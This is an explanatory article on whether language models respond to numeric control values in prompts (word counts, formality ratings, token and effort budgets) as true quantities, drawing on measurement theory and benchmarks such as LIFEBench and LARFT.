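# Do language models treat numbers in instructions as real quantities?

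## What it means to treat a number as a quantity

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions as text, and people often include numbers in that text. One person asks for a 300-word product description, and another asks for a letter with formality 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A student tells the model to answer only if it is at least 75% sure, and a company instructs its assistant to be 80% safe and 20% helpful. Each has an amount in mind and expects a different number to give a different output.

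Experiments can test whether a model treats a number as a quantity by checking both the order and the size of changes in its output. If the order is right, formality 6 gives a more formal letter than formality 4. If the size is right, a request for 600 words gives a text twice as long as a request for 300. A model's output can change in the right order but by the wrong amount. A model can also respond to the number as a loose label, as if "300 words" just meant "fairly short".

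A *control value* is a number that someone puts in a prompt to set how much of something the output has. The *response curve* is the measured output plotted against the control value, with everything else in the prompt held fixed.

### From prompt to output

A language model receives a number as text, whereas a thermostat receives its setting as a magnitude. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an ID, which is its position in the vocabulary and need not follow the number's value. In the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, 10 has ID 605, 11 has 806, 12 has 717 and 20 has 508, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026). Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 split the same numbers into digits, so 20 becomes a 2 and then a 0. For each ID, the model looks up a list of learned numbers called the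 token's embedding. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) points out that nothing in this process explicitly gives the model the number's value. The model has to learn from running text that 154 is slightly more than 153, and many numbers appear there too rarely for it to learn much about them.

Models differ a lot in how well they learn this. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose between test tubes. For example, the task needs a concentration of about 785 parts per million, and the tubes contain 685 and 791. The 791 tube is much closer in value, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, chose the wrong tube in about 37% of such cases, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47%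 and 0.4%. Both models have a single token for every integer up to 999, so tokenization alone cannot explain the gap between them on three-digit numbers. Written digits also influence embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 such models, the similarity between two numbers followed their digits more closely than their values.

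A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. The temperature setting controls how readily the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable one, but the text can still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, because the load on the server changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. A model's response to a control value is therefore a distribution of outputs, and a point on a response curve is usually the mean of many runs. If a model's texts average 300 words but range from 150 to 450, a user who runs the prompt once may get a text far from 300 words.

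How a model responds to instructions also depends on its training. The first stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues text, and it may treat an instruction as the start of a document to continue. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides training after pretraining into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches the format of requests and answers. Preference fine-tuning moves the model towards answers that people prefer. The newest part uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, in which each of the model's outputs is scored and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. It is harder to train a model to match a number for formality than for word count, because a program can't check formality in the same way that it can count words.

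Formality is also harder to measure. Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat, and evidence that judges favour text they generated. Agreement also depends on which humans the judge is compared with. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. A response curve for formality therefore plots one judge's scores, and another rater's scores might produce a different curve.

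### Names, ranks, equal steps and ratios

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1930s, when a committee of the British Association spent seven years debating whether a sensation such as loudness can be measured. Its members never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that people use numbers under different rules, which can be told apart by asking how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

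Stevens described four kinds of scale, each of which keeps the properties of the ones before it. Football shirt numbers form a nominal scale. They serve only as names, and would identify the players just as well if any two were swapped. The hardness scale for minerals is ordinal. It gives ranks, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. Celsius is an interval scale. Its steps are equal, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but its zero is a convention, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Length and weight are ratio scales. Converting inches to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so an object twice as long as another is still twice as long after the conversion.

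A model can use a control value in each of these ways. If the values 1 to 7 each produce a recognisable style of letter, but the styles come in no particular order of formality, the model is using the numbers as names. If each higher value reliably produces a more formal letter, the model is using them as ranks. The steps are equal if moving from 2 to 3 adds as much formality as moving from 5 to 6. The values work as ratios if doubling the number requested doubles the output, which makes sense for word counts but hardly for formality, because nobody has defined zero formality.

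So the four opening requests do not all call for the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that Stevens considered counting the foremost ratio scale, but later put counts and probabilities in a separate class, which he called absolute scales, because their unit is not open to choice. 300 words means 300, and 75% means right 75 times in 100. The entry adds that when people rate how strongly they agree with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. The same is true of formality, so we can fairly expect a model to get the order right, but we can expect equal steps only relative to some rater's scale. "80% safe and 20% helpful" is the least clear of the four. Replacing the numbers with 8 and 2 would change nothing if they are the relative weights of the two aims, since only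 the ratio would matter, but it would make a very different instruction if they are target scores.

Statisticians have long criticized this typology. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its revival as a guide for designing statistical software. They argue that this use ignores both the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Their objection is a good reason not to choose statistics solely by scale type, but a weaker reason not to use the four types as a list of things a model's behaviour might show.

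### Five ways a model can respond

The simplest response is none: the curve is flat, and the letter for formality 2 reads like the letter for formality 6.

A model may also treat the number as a label, associating "500 words" with a school essay and "10 out of 10" with superlatives. A model that has learned such associations can do well on familiar values but go wrong on values like 470 or 9.3, for which it has none.

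If the number sets only the order, the response curve is *monotonic*, meaning that a higher control value never gives less of the thing requested, but may give the same amount or any amount more. One special case is the *step response*, which stays flat and then jumps at some value.

A *compressed response* has the right order but a narrower range than the request. The model overshoots at the low end and undershoots at the high end, or keeps everything near its usual output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, found what looks like a clear case. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B style settings such as "formality: 2/7", varied the number from 1 to 7, and had an LLM judge rate the result on the same scale. Each extra point in the prompt raised the rating by 0.32 of a point on average, so going from 1 to 7 raised it by about two points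 instead of six. The judge's agreement with three human raters was only moderate, and it may avoid the ends of the scale. That cannot fully explain the small increase, because the same judge's ratings rose by 0.61 of a point per step for a method that adjusts the model's token probabilities directly.

The most demanding standard is a *proportional* response, in which multiplying the control value by some factor multiplies the measured output by the same factor. A proportional response can still miss the requested value, as when a model always writes 30% less than asked.

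### Three models and four lengths

Researchers usually summarize a response curve with one or two numbers, and which numbers they choose can change the conclusion. Suppose we ask three hypothetical models for 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. Model A returns 70, 140, 280 and 560. Model B returns 150, 220, 330 and 480. Model C returns 120, 120, 600 and 600.

Spearman correlation measures how closely the order of the outputs matches the order of the requests. It is the ordinary correlation between their ranks, with both ranked from lowest to highest, and it runs from −1 (order reversed) to 1 (order kept throughout). *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), where the "dose" is a graded change to a model's internal state, uses it because it summarises order without requiring a straight-line response. Stevens had a reservation about rank correlation because it treats the gaps between successive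 ranks as equal. A value of 1 still means that the order was kept throughout, but values between −1 and 1 are harder to interpret.

The slope measures how much the output rises for each extra unit requested, along the straight line that best fits the points. Mean relative error measures how far the outputs fall from the requests, as a share of each request. With $x_i$ for the requests, $y_i$ for the outputs and $n$ for their number:

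$$\text{slope}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\qquad\qquad \text{mean relative error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{|y_i-x_i|}{x_i}$$

Model B's relative errors are 50%, 10%, 17.5% and 40%, which average to 29%. Model C's tied outputs share ranks (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5), which lowers its Spearman correlation to 0.89. *Exact compliance*, the share of outputs that match the requested value, is zero for all three models.

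| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words returned | 70, 140, 280, 560 | 150, 220, 330, 480 | 120, 120, 600, 600 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Slope | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Mean relative error | 30% | 29% | 34% |
| Exact compliance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Growth at each doubling of the request | ×2, ×2, ×2 | ×1.47, ×1.50, ×1.45 | ×1, ×5, ×1 |

Only Model A is proportional, and none of the standard metrics singles it out. It has the same Spearman correlation as Model B, whose outputs grow by a factor of 3.2 while the requests grow by a factor of 8. Model B has a slightly lower mean relative error, and Model C has the best slope despite producing just two lengths. The bottom row of the table separates the models because it follows the curve from point to point instead of averaging over it. The mean slope of 0.32 that Zhang and colleagues measured is ambiguous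 in the same way, since it fits both a gentle rise across the whole scale and a flat stretch with one jump.

Other invented models get even more misleading scores. One adds 300 words to every request, writing 400, 500, 700 and 1,100 words. Its output lengths are in perfect order and have a slope of exactly 1, but its mean relative error is 141%. Another writes 100 words every time and scores 25% on exact compliance, better than A, B or C, because one of the four requests happens to be for 100 words.

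A user who wants 300 words can get them by asking Model A for about 430 or Model B for about 340, because each model's output length varies regularly enough with the requested length to work out what to ask for. Model C has no recorded outputs between 120 and 600 words. It may treat 100 and 200 as "short" and 400 and 800 as "long", or it may have further steps that the four requests did not hit. Finding out would require testing more values, including some held out of training.

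### Whether behaviour can settle it

Someone could accept every figure in the table and still deny that Model A treats the number as a quantity. Perhaps it has a stored length for each familiar request, and the lengths happen to be in proportion. No finite set of tests can rule that out, because the model could have stored enough lengths to cover every value tested.

What it means for a model to treat a number as a quantity depends on what one thinks a quantity is. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended operationalism, the view that a concept such as length means nothing beyond the operations people use to measure it. On that view, a model that passes every test of following a number is following it, and there is no further fact to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out the case for realism, the view that a measurement estimates something that exists whether or not anyone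 measures it. A realist can say that the model either has an internal magnitude or lacks one, and that its outputs are only evidence of which is true.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, think the question can be answered without testing individual models. They argue that a written description leaves out part of the numerical record behind it, and that no model trained on descriptions can recover the missing part, however large the model is. All three have ties to Duo Dimensio, a company that has built the kind of system they recommend instead. Their argument is sound for descriptions, but it does not apply to the requests at the start of this section, because a prompt such as "write 300 words" contains the whole number. Their argument about confidence is stronger. When a model writes that it is 75% sure, the figure is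 generated text like the rest of its answer, and they point out that a model may have learned how people express confidence without learning how often they are right. One can still test whether a given model's figures match its accuracy.

Looking inside the model doesn't settle the question by itself either, because an orderly arrangement of numbers there does not prove that the output depends on it. Cacioli found that in six models, the internal states for one-digit and two-digit numbers are further apart than the numbers' values alone would predict. In one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, he shifted the states along the direction that separates the two groups and measured how strongly the model favored the larger of two numbers. The shift had a large effect in early layers but almost none in later layers, where the separation was clearest.

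Experiments can answer only a narrower question, about a given model, kind of output and range of values. They can show whether larger requested values give larger outputs, whether equal steps in the request give equal steps in the output, and whether doubling the request doubles the output. They can also show whether this still holds for unusual values, such as 317 words, for which the model is unlikely to have a stored answer. A model that passed all these tests might still be using a very large lookup table, but that wouldn't matter to someone who needs 317 words.

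## Word counts and token budgets: numbers with a unit

Length is the easiest kind of control value to test, because a program can count the words in a reply, but it is still hard for a model to get right. The user asks for a number of words, but the model writes tokens. Common English words take one token each and rarer ones take two or more, so the number of tokens doesn't fix the number of words. The model also has no built-in counter, so unless it writes a tally into its text, it has to estimate the length so far from the text itself, again at every token. It also has to plan an ending that fits the requested length. A reply stops when the model generates a special end token, which is usually improbable until the text seems finished. Even a model that counted perfectly could miss a 300-word target if it had planned five paragraphs of 100 words each.

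### Words, characters, sentences and tokens

Characters are among the harder units for a model to count because a token's ID does not show how the token is spelled. In the letter-counting tests in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the true count, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Writing to a character limit is a different task, but a model that can't count the letters in a given text has no obvious way of doing it.

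Sentences should be easier to count than words, because they end in visible punctuation and people usually ask for only a few. But a sentence count constrains length much less, since five sentences can hold 40 words or 200.

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct estimated the length of its own output much better in words than in tokens, even though it writes in tokens. It also kept to word limits better than to token limits. Perhaps this is because people often mention word counts in the texts that models learn from, and rarely mention token counts. Token limits also vary in meaning between models, since two models with different tokenizers will write different amounts of text for the same 200 tokens.

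### LIFEBench

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 tasks in English and Chinese, which covered answering questions, summarizing long documents, solving reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task came with ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192, and each length was worded as "equal to", "at most" and "at least", for 10,800 requests. Length is measured in words for English and characters for Chinese, and the figures for each target length combine the two languages.

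The benchmark has two measures. Length deviation (LD) is the miss as a share of the target, and is negative when the output is too short. Length score (LS) converts that miss into a number between 0 and 100. For "equal to" requests:

$$\text{LD}=\frac{L_{\text{output}}-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}\qquad\qquad \text{LS}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5\,\text{LD}} & \text{if } \text{LD}<0\\ 100\,e^{-2\,\text{LD}} & \text{if } \text{LD}\ge 0\end{cases}$$

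The score falls faster when an output is too short than when it is too long, because a user can trim a long text more easily than extend a short one. An output at half the target length scores 8, and one at one and a half times the target scores 37. The paper's appendix gives 22.3 for the second case, which does not follow from the formula. For "at most" and "at least", any output on the permitted side of the target scores 100.

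A model can get a low length score because longer requests don't reliably produce longer outputs, because its outputs aren't proportional to the requests, or only because they miss the exact target. Of the three invented models in the earlier example, Model A is the only one whose outputs are proportional to the requests, but it scores lowest. It always writes 30% too little, which gives it a score of 22 at every target. Model B, whose outputs grow much more slowly than the requests, averages 43, and Model C, which produces only two lengths, averages 37.

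Twenty-three of the 26 real models averaged below 60 on "equal to" instructions. OpenAI's o3-mini led with 75.4, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on (61.3) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). Scores on "at most" instructions were far higher but mean little, because a model that wrote ten words every time would score 100 on all of them.

Accuracy varied a lot between requests for tens of words and requests for thousands. o3-mini missed by 1% on average at 16 words, 6% at 512, 16% at 4,096 and 66% at 8,192. These misses imply that as the request grew 256-fold, from 16 to 4,096 words, o3-mini's average output grew between 210-fold and 300-fold, which is roughly proportional. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the reasoning mode was most accurate in the middle of the range, missing by 91% at 16 words, 9% at 512 and 42% at 8,192. A few very long answers probably caused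 much of the 91%, because its length score at 16 words was 58.5, and a model that always wrote 91% too much would have scored 16.

The "at least" results allow a fuller reconstruction of average output lengths for long requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report the average shortfall at each target, counting any output above the target as exactly on target. Subtracting the shortfall from the target gives an average length. This is a lower bound because it leaves out any excess, but it should be close to the true average for the weaker models at the longest targets, since few of their outputs came near the target.

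| Words requested ("at least") | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,600 | 2,900 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,000 | 1,900 | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| o3-mini | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 7,200 |

GPT-4o mini does not always write more when asked for more. Its output length levels off at around 1,500 words and then falls, so a request for 8,192 words produces less text than a request for 4,096. Its output limit of 16,384 tokens left room for 8,192 English words, so the limit does not explain the shortfall. Refusals may explain the final drop. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, refusals and outputs that broke off early made up more than 10% of responses to requests for 8,192 words.

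DeepSeek-V3 writes more when asked for more, but its output grows more slowly than the requested length. Successive doublings of the request multiply its output by about 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the same pattern, but less strongly. o3-mini nearly doubles its output each time, and its main weakness is that it doesn't match the requested length exactly.

o3-mini's results also depend on the words around the number. When the request was for at least 8,192 words it fell 12% short on average, so it is able to write that much. When the request was for exactly 8,192, it missed by 66%. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) is an audit of this kind of sensitivity.

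In a separate test, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked the models to continue source texts of different lengths, and 21 of the 26 followed length instructions less well as the source got longer. Nearly all models also did worse in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much in Chinese. The cause could be the language or counting in characters, and LIFEBench can't separate the two because the language and the counting unit always change together.

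All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The table shows that a curve can be nearly proportional up to some length and flat beyond it, but it doesn't show where this happens for current models. Some later scores can't be compared with these. *Length Value Model* (2026), for example, includes a version of LIFEBench that keeps the tasks and targets but counts length in tokens.

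### Knowing a length and producing one

Models may miss length targets because they don't keep an accurate count of what they have written. To test this, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked each model to end its output with a word count. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested number even when its text had a different length. Other models overshot short targets and reported too few words, and undershot long targets and reported too many. In both cases the reported count was wrong in the direction of the target, as it would be if the model were partly repeating the instruction instead of measuring the text.

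Xiao and colleagues compared three small models' estimates of their output length with the true length, and found that the errors grew as the texts got longer. This may not mean that the models judge longer texts less accurately, because the study measured errors in absolute terms. A model that always misjudges length by 10% is off by 10 tokens in a text of 100 and by 100 tokens in a text of 1,000. They also found that the Qwen3 models with better estimates kept to length limits better, but a correlation across so few models cannot show that better estimates lead to better control.

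Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, tested that directly by training four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to state how many words a text contained. The training barely changed how well the models followed length instructions. Llama-3.2-3B's length score went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8.

The researchers call this a "cognition-action gap". They use "cognition" to mean an internal representation of length, which training on counting should improve, and "action" to mean writing a text of the requested length. Such a gap makes sense because counting the words in a finished text does not require planning where the text will end.

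Their own method, LARFT, trains both abilities together. For the reinforcement learning, the model writes four outputs for each request, and each output earns a reward of

$$R=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|L_{\text{output}}-L_{\text{target}}|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

The model gets almost full reward for a near miss, so it receives useful feedback long before it hits a target exactly. The training software also turns the same outputs into counting exercises. If the model wrote 340 words when asked for 300, the software shows it that text, asks how many words it contains, and trains it to answer 340. The counting exercises have the most weight at the start of training and none by the end.

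On LIFEBench, LARFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's length score from 54 to 81 and cut its average miss from 31% to 11%. Reinforcement learning without the counting exercises raised the score to 71. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 44 to 78 with LARFT, and to 67 without the counting exercises. Averaged over the four models, training on counting first and then on following length instructions scored about 4 points above reinforcement learning alone and 3 below LARFT. Counting practice therefore helped, and it helped more when the model was learning to follow length instructions at the same time.

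Fine-tuning the models to imitate suitable texts made them worse, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54 to 30. Zhang, Du and colleagues suggest that imitation shows a model only correct examples, so it never learns what makes a length wrong, and that long texts dominate the training.

With an average miss of 11%, a model should rarely write less when asked for more. LIFEBench's targets double each time, so if a model misses two neighbouring targets by less than a third each, its average output must still be longer for the larger one. The remaining errors are then mostly failures to hit the exact length. But the training requests ran from 10 to 4,000 words and the tests also stopped below 4,000, so the results don't show what happens at 8,192 words, where the older models did worst.

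The researchers also fitted a simple model to predict the length of Qwen2.5-7B's finished reply from the network's internal state at the reply's first token. The predictions became useful from about the tenth layer on and were best for the version trained with LARFT. This is evidence that the network holds some information about the final length before it has written anything to count.

### Budgets for reasoning

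Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes time and costs money. A developer can limit those steps with a token budget. Unlike a word count, this budget is normally a ceiling. A model that solves an easy problem in 200 tokens stays within a budget of either 2,000 or 20,000. Its token use on easy problems should therefore stay flat as the budget grows, since increasing it in proportion would be wasteful. On hard problems, the developer wants the model to reach the best answer it can within the limit.

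The crudest method is to stop the reasoning when the budget runs out and make the model answer at once. It is called budget forcing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, proposed a gentler one. They trained a small separate network to estimate how much reasoning remains, and used its estimates to adjust the main model's token probabilities. Let $X$ be the question, $Y_{<t}$ the reasoning so far, $Y_t$ the next token, $L_t$ the length still to come and $B$ the budget. Then

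$$p(Y_t\mid X,Y_{<t},\,L_t\le B-t)\;\propto\;p(Y_t\mid X,Y_{<t})\cdot\Pr(L_t\le B-t\mid X,Y_{<t},Y_t)$$

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for a token. The second is the estimated chance of finishing within the budget if that token comes next. As the budget runs down, tokens that start a new approach become less likely and tokens that lead to a conclusion become more likely. To save computation, the software makes this adjustment only at the start of each paragraph.

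On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 61.9% right with no limit, using 3,435 reasoning tokens on average. With budget forcing, it averaged 1,797 tokens and got 50.7% right. With guidance, it averaged a similar 1,820 tokens but got 57.8% right. The way a system enforces a budget can therefore affect accuracy considerably, even when average token use is about the same.

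In both methods, software outside the model counts the tokens and acts on the count. The model doesn't need to read the number, so these results don't show that it understands the budget. This differs from systems such as L1, a reasoning model trained to follow a length written in its prompt.

### Settings that developers offer

Several companies have moved from numeric thinking budgets to named levels. Developers could set a budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google warns in *Gemini の思考* ("Gemini's thinking") that the model may go over or under it. Gemini 3 uses named levels such as low or high, according to Vercel, which provides access to many developers' models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error if a request contains a numeric thinking budget, and Anthropic tells developers to set an effort level instead.

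Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The company calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The levels have an order but no unit, and the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic advises developers to control length through the prompt. A request such as "write 300 words" is therefore still useful for specifying length, which the effort setting can't do.

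OpenAI's models also take a level of reasoning effort, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains. The available levels vary by model. Docker, whose software connects to these models, lists only low, medium and high for older ones such as o3-mini, and adds "none" and "max" for GPT-5.6 and later. A separate verbosity setting, introduced with GPT-5, controls how concise the output is. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, lists the verbosity options as low, medium and high.

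A named level can still reach the model as text. Anthropic's servers write the effort value into the prompt, according to the company's *Steering thinking*. An unofficial post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, claims that GPT-5.1 receives verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10, with 1 for low, 2 for medium and 5 for high, and effort as 16, 64 or 256. If that is right, the named levels stand for control values the company chose for the user, and high effort would not necessarily use 16 times as many tokens as low effort.

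Anthropic has also brought back a numeric budget, described in *Task budgets*, for long tasks in which the model uses tools many times. A developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the server inserts a running countdown of the tokens left, so the model only has to pace its work. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt.

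Anthropic's `max_tokens` setting, by contrast, is a hard limit that cuts off the output when it is reached, even in the middle of a sentence. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a similar limit on spending, in which the platform adds up the cost of an agent's session and pauses the session at the cap.

| Setting | What the developer sends | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (Anthropic); reasoning effort and verbosity (OpenAI) | A named level | It guides the model's behaviour |
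| Thinking budget (Gemini 2.5) | A number of tokens | The model may go over or under it |
| Task budget (Anthropic) | A number of tokens | The model reads a countdown and paces itself |
| `max_tokens` (Anthropic) | A number of tokens | The server cuts off the output |
| Session budget (Anthropic) | An amount of money | The platform pauses the session |

Only the first three rows can show how a model responds to a number. A test that mistook `max_tokens` for an instruction would find that no output exceeded the limit, but only because the server enforces it.

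### When the model uses a word counter

Suppose a model can run programs. When a user asks for 300 words, it writes a draft, runs a word counter, gets 341, then trims and recounts until the count is 300. If it does this for every request, its response curve is a perfectly straight line. Does it treat the number as a quantity?

One reason to say no is that the program does all the measuring, and the rest of the procedure needs only the order of the numbers. A model that could identify 341 as more than 300, but not by how much, could still delete a few words, count again, and repeat until it reached 300. A proportional curve can therefore appear even if the model uses only the order of the numbers.

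A model that checks its word count with a program is doing what a human writer does with a word processor, and nobody concludes that the writer doesn't know what 300 words means. There is no sharp line between using a tool and counting unaided. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) prompts the model to count words as it generates them and then turn the result into clean text. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write countdown markers into its output. Willison (May 2025) quoted a passage from Claude's system prompt, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, that told it to number each word before answering a question about a word count. In LIFEBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode sometimes drafted a reply, counted its words and revised it, which helped with short targets but not with long ones. In all these cases the model reads the count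 from its own text. It would be odd to accept that count but reject the same number when it comes from a program.

The revisions can show how much the model contributes beyond the counter. If it removes about 40 words when the draft is 41 over and about 400 when the draft is 400 over, it is using the size of the difference. If it removes one sentence in both cases, it is using only the direction. An experimenter could also make the counter inaccurate. If the counter reported 30 words too few, a model that relied on it completely would deliver 330 words when asked for 300. A model that can estimate length without the counter might detect an error as large as half the count.

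A model and a word counter together meet a user's request for 300 words, and it makes no difference to the user which of them did the counting. But this does not work for requests such as a level of formality, where there is nothing to count.

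## Tone and personality on a scale: numbers without a unit

Anyone can check whether a text has 300 words, but there is no agreed standard for formality 6 out of 7. One user may have a cover letter in mind and another a diplomatic note, so exact compliance is undefined. At most, a user can expect higher numbers to produce more formal text, in roughly even steps, from the most casual to the most formal the task allows.

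Measurements of even steps and full range both depend on the rater, because a rater that avoids the ends of its scale can give very different letters similar scores. One way to avoid this is to ask the rater which of two texts is more formal, because the comparison doesn't require knowing what a 6 means.

### A scale built from comparisons

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, used such comparisons in the first systematic attempt to measure graded control. They tested anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness at ten control values, from 0 to 9, with 300 questions for each attribute. For conciseness they simply counted words. For the others, GPT-4 read pairs of replies and picked the one that showed more of the attribute. The Elo system, best known for ranking chess players, then turned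 these picks into ratings. If two replies have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the predicted chance that GPT-4 picks the first is

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

A gap of 100 points therefore means a 64% chance. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" is near the bottom at about 860, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" is near the top at about 2,130. The ten levels are about 140 points apart, so GPT-4 should pick the angrier of two neighbouring levels about 69% of the time.

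Equal gaps in rating mean equal odds, which makes this an interval scale in Stevens's sense and gives "even steps" a definite meaning. But the unit is how reliably GPT-4 can tell two texts apart, so a less consistent judge would give the same texts a narrower range of ratings. Zhou and colleagues checked the scale against human annotators. The annotators' choices followed the predicted percentages closely when GPT-4 was the judge and less closely when GPT-3.5 was.

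To set the range, they looked through example texts and fixed a lowest and a highest rating for each attribute. A straight line between the two gives the ideal rating $r_c^*$ for each control value $c$. Calibration error is the average distance between that line and the mean rating $r_c$ of the replies, over $n$ control values:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}|r_c-r_c^*|,\qquad r_c^*=R_{\min}+\frac{c}{n-1}(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$$

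Consistency is the spread of ratings among replies to different questions at the same control value.

GPT-4 did best, with errors between 0.45 and 0.79 on the five attributes. The errors appear to be measured in levels of the ten-level scale. If so, a model that ignored the control value and always wrote at the middle of the scale would have an error of 2.5. Mistral-7B did worse than that on understandability, with an error of 3.70. Larger models were not reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had larger errors than the 7-billion-parameter one on anger, happiness and formality, and smaller errors on the other two attributes.

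Individual replies were much less predictable than the averages. GPT-4's spread was 1.0 to 1.3 levels on the four rated attributes. If the ratings at each level follow a bell curve, a reply written for one level would be rated lower than one written for the level below it 25% to 30% of the time.

However, the control value only selected a phrase, such as "mildly annoyed", to put in the prompt, so none of the models received a digit. Zhou and colleagues chose the phrases from 20 candidates by testing which ones gave the best curve, and the best set differed from model to model. Their results show that GPT-4 can produce about ten levels of anger, on average, once someone has found the right phrase for each. They didn't test whether "anger: 6" would have the same effect as the phrase for level 6.

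### Numeric prompts against adjusted probabilities

Zhang and colleagues did put digits in the prompt in the experiment described earlier, which gave the compressed response. They tested 35 style attributes in 30 settings, of which ten controlled one attribute, ten controlled two at once, and ten controlled three. As a baseline, they placed the numeric instruction before a writing request taken from real users' chats.

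Their own method keeps the number out of the prompt. At every token, the software runs the model once with an instruction such as "be formal" and once without it. The difference between the two log-probabilities of a token $x$ is the effect of the instruction, and a factor $\lambda$ scales that effect up or down:

$$\log p_\lambda(x)=\log p(x\mid\text{without})+\lambda\,\big[\log p(x\mid\text{with})-\log p(x\mid\text{without})\big]$$

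The software has to rescale the formula's scores into probabilities. At $\lambda=0$ the instruction has no effect, and at $\lambda=1$ it has its ordinary effect. Values above 1 exaggerate that effect, and negative values push the text in the opposite direction.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the average slopes were again about 0.3 for numeric prompts and 0.6 for the adjusted probabilities. The second method had the steeper slope on 29 of the 35 attributes, or 30 by another count in the same paper. Both methods weakened when several attributes were active:

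| Attributes controlled at once | Slope, numeric prompt | Slope, adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Going from 1 to 7 in the prompt raised the judge's rating by about 2.7 points when the prompt set a single attribute, and raised each rating by about 1.6 points when it set three.

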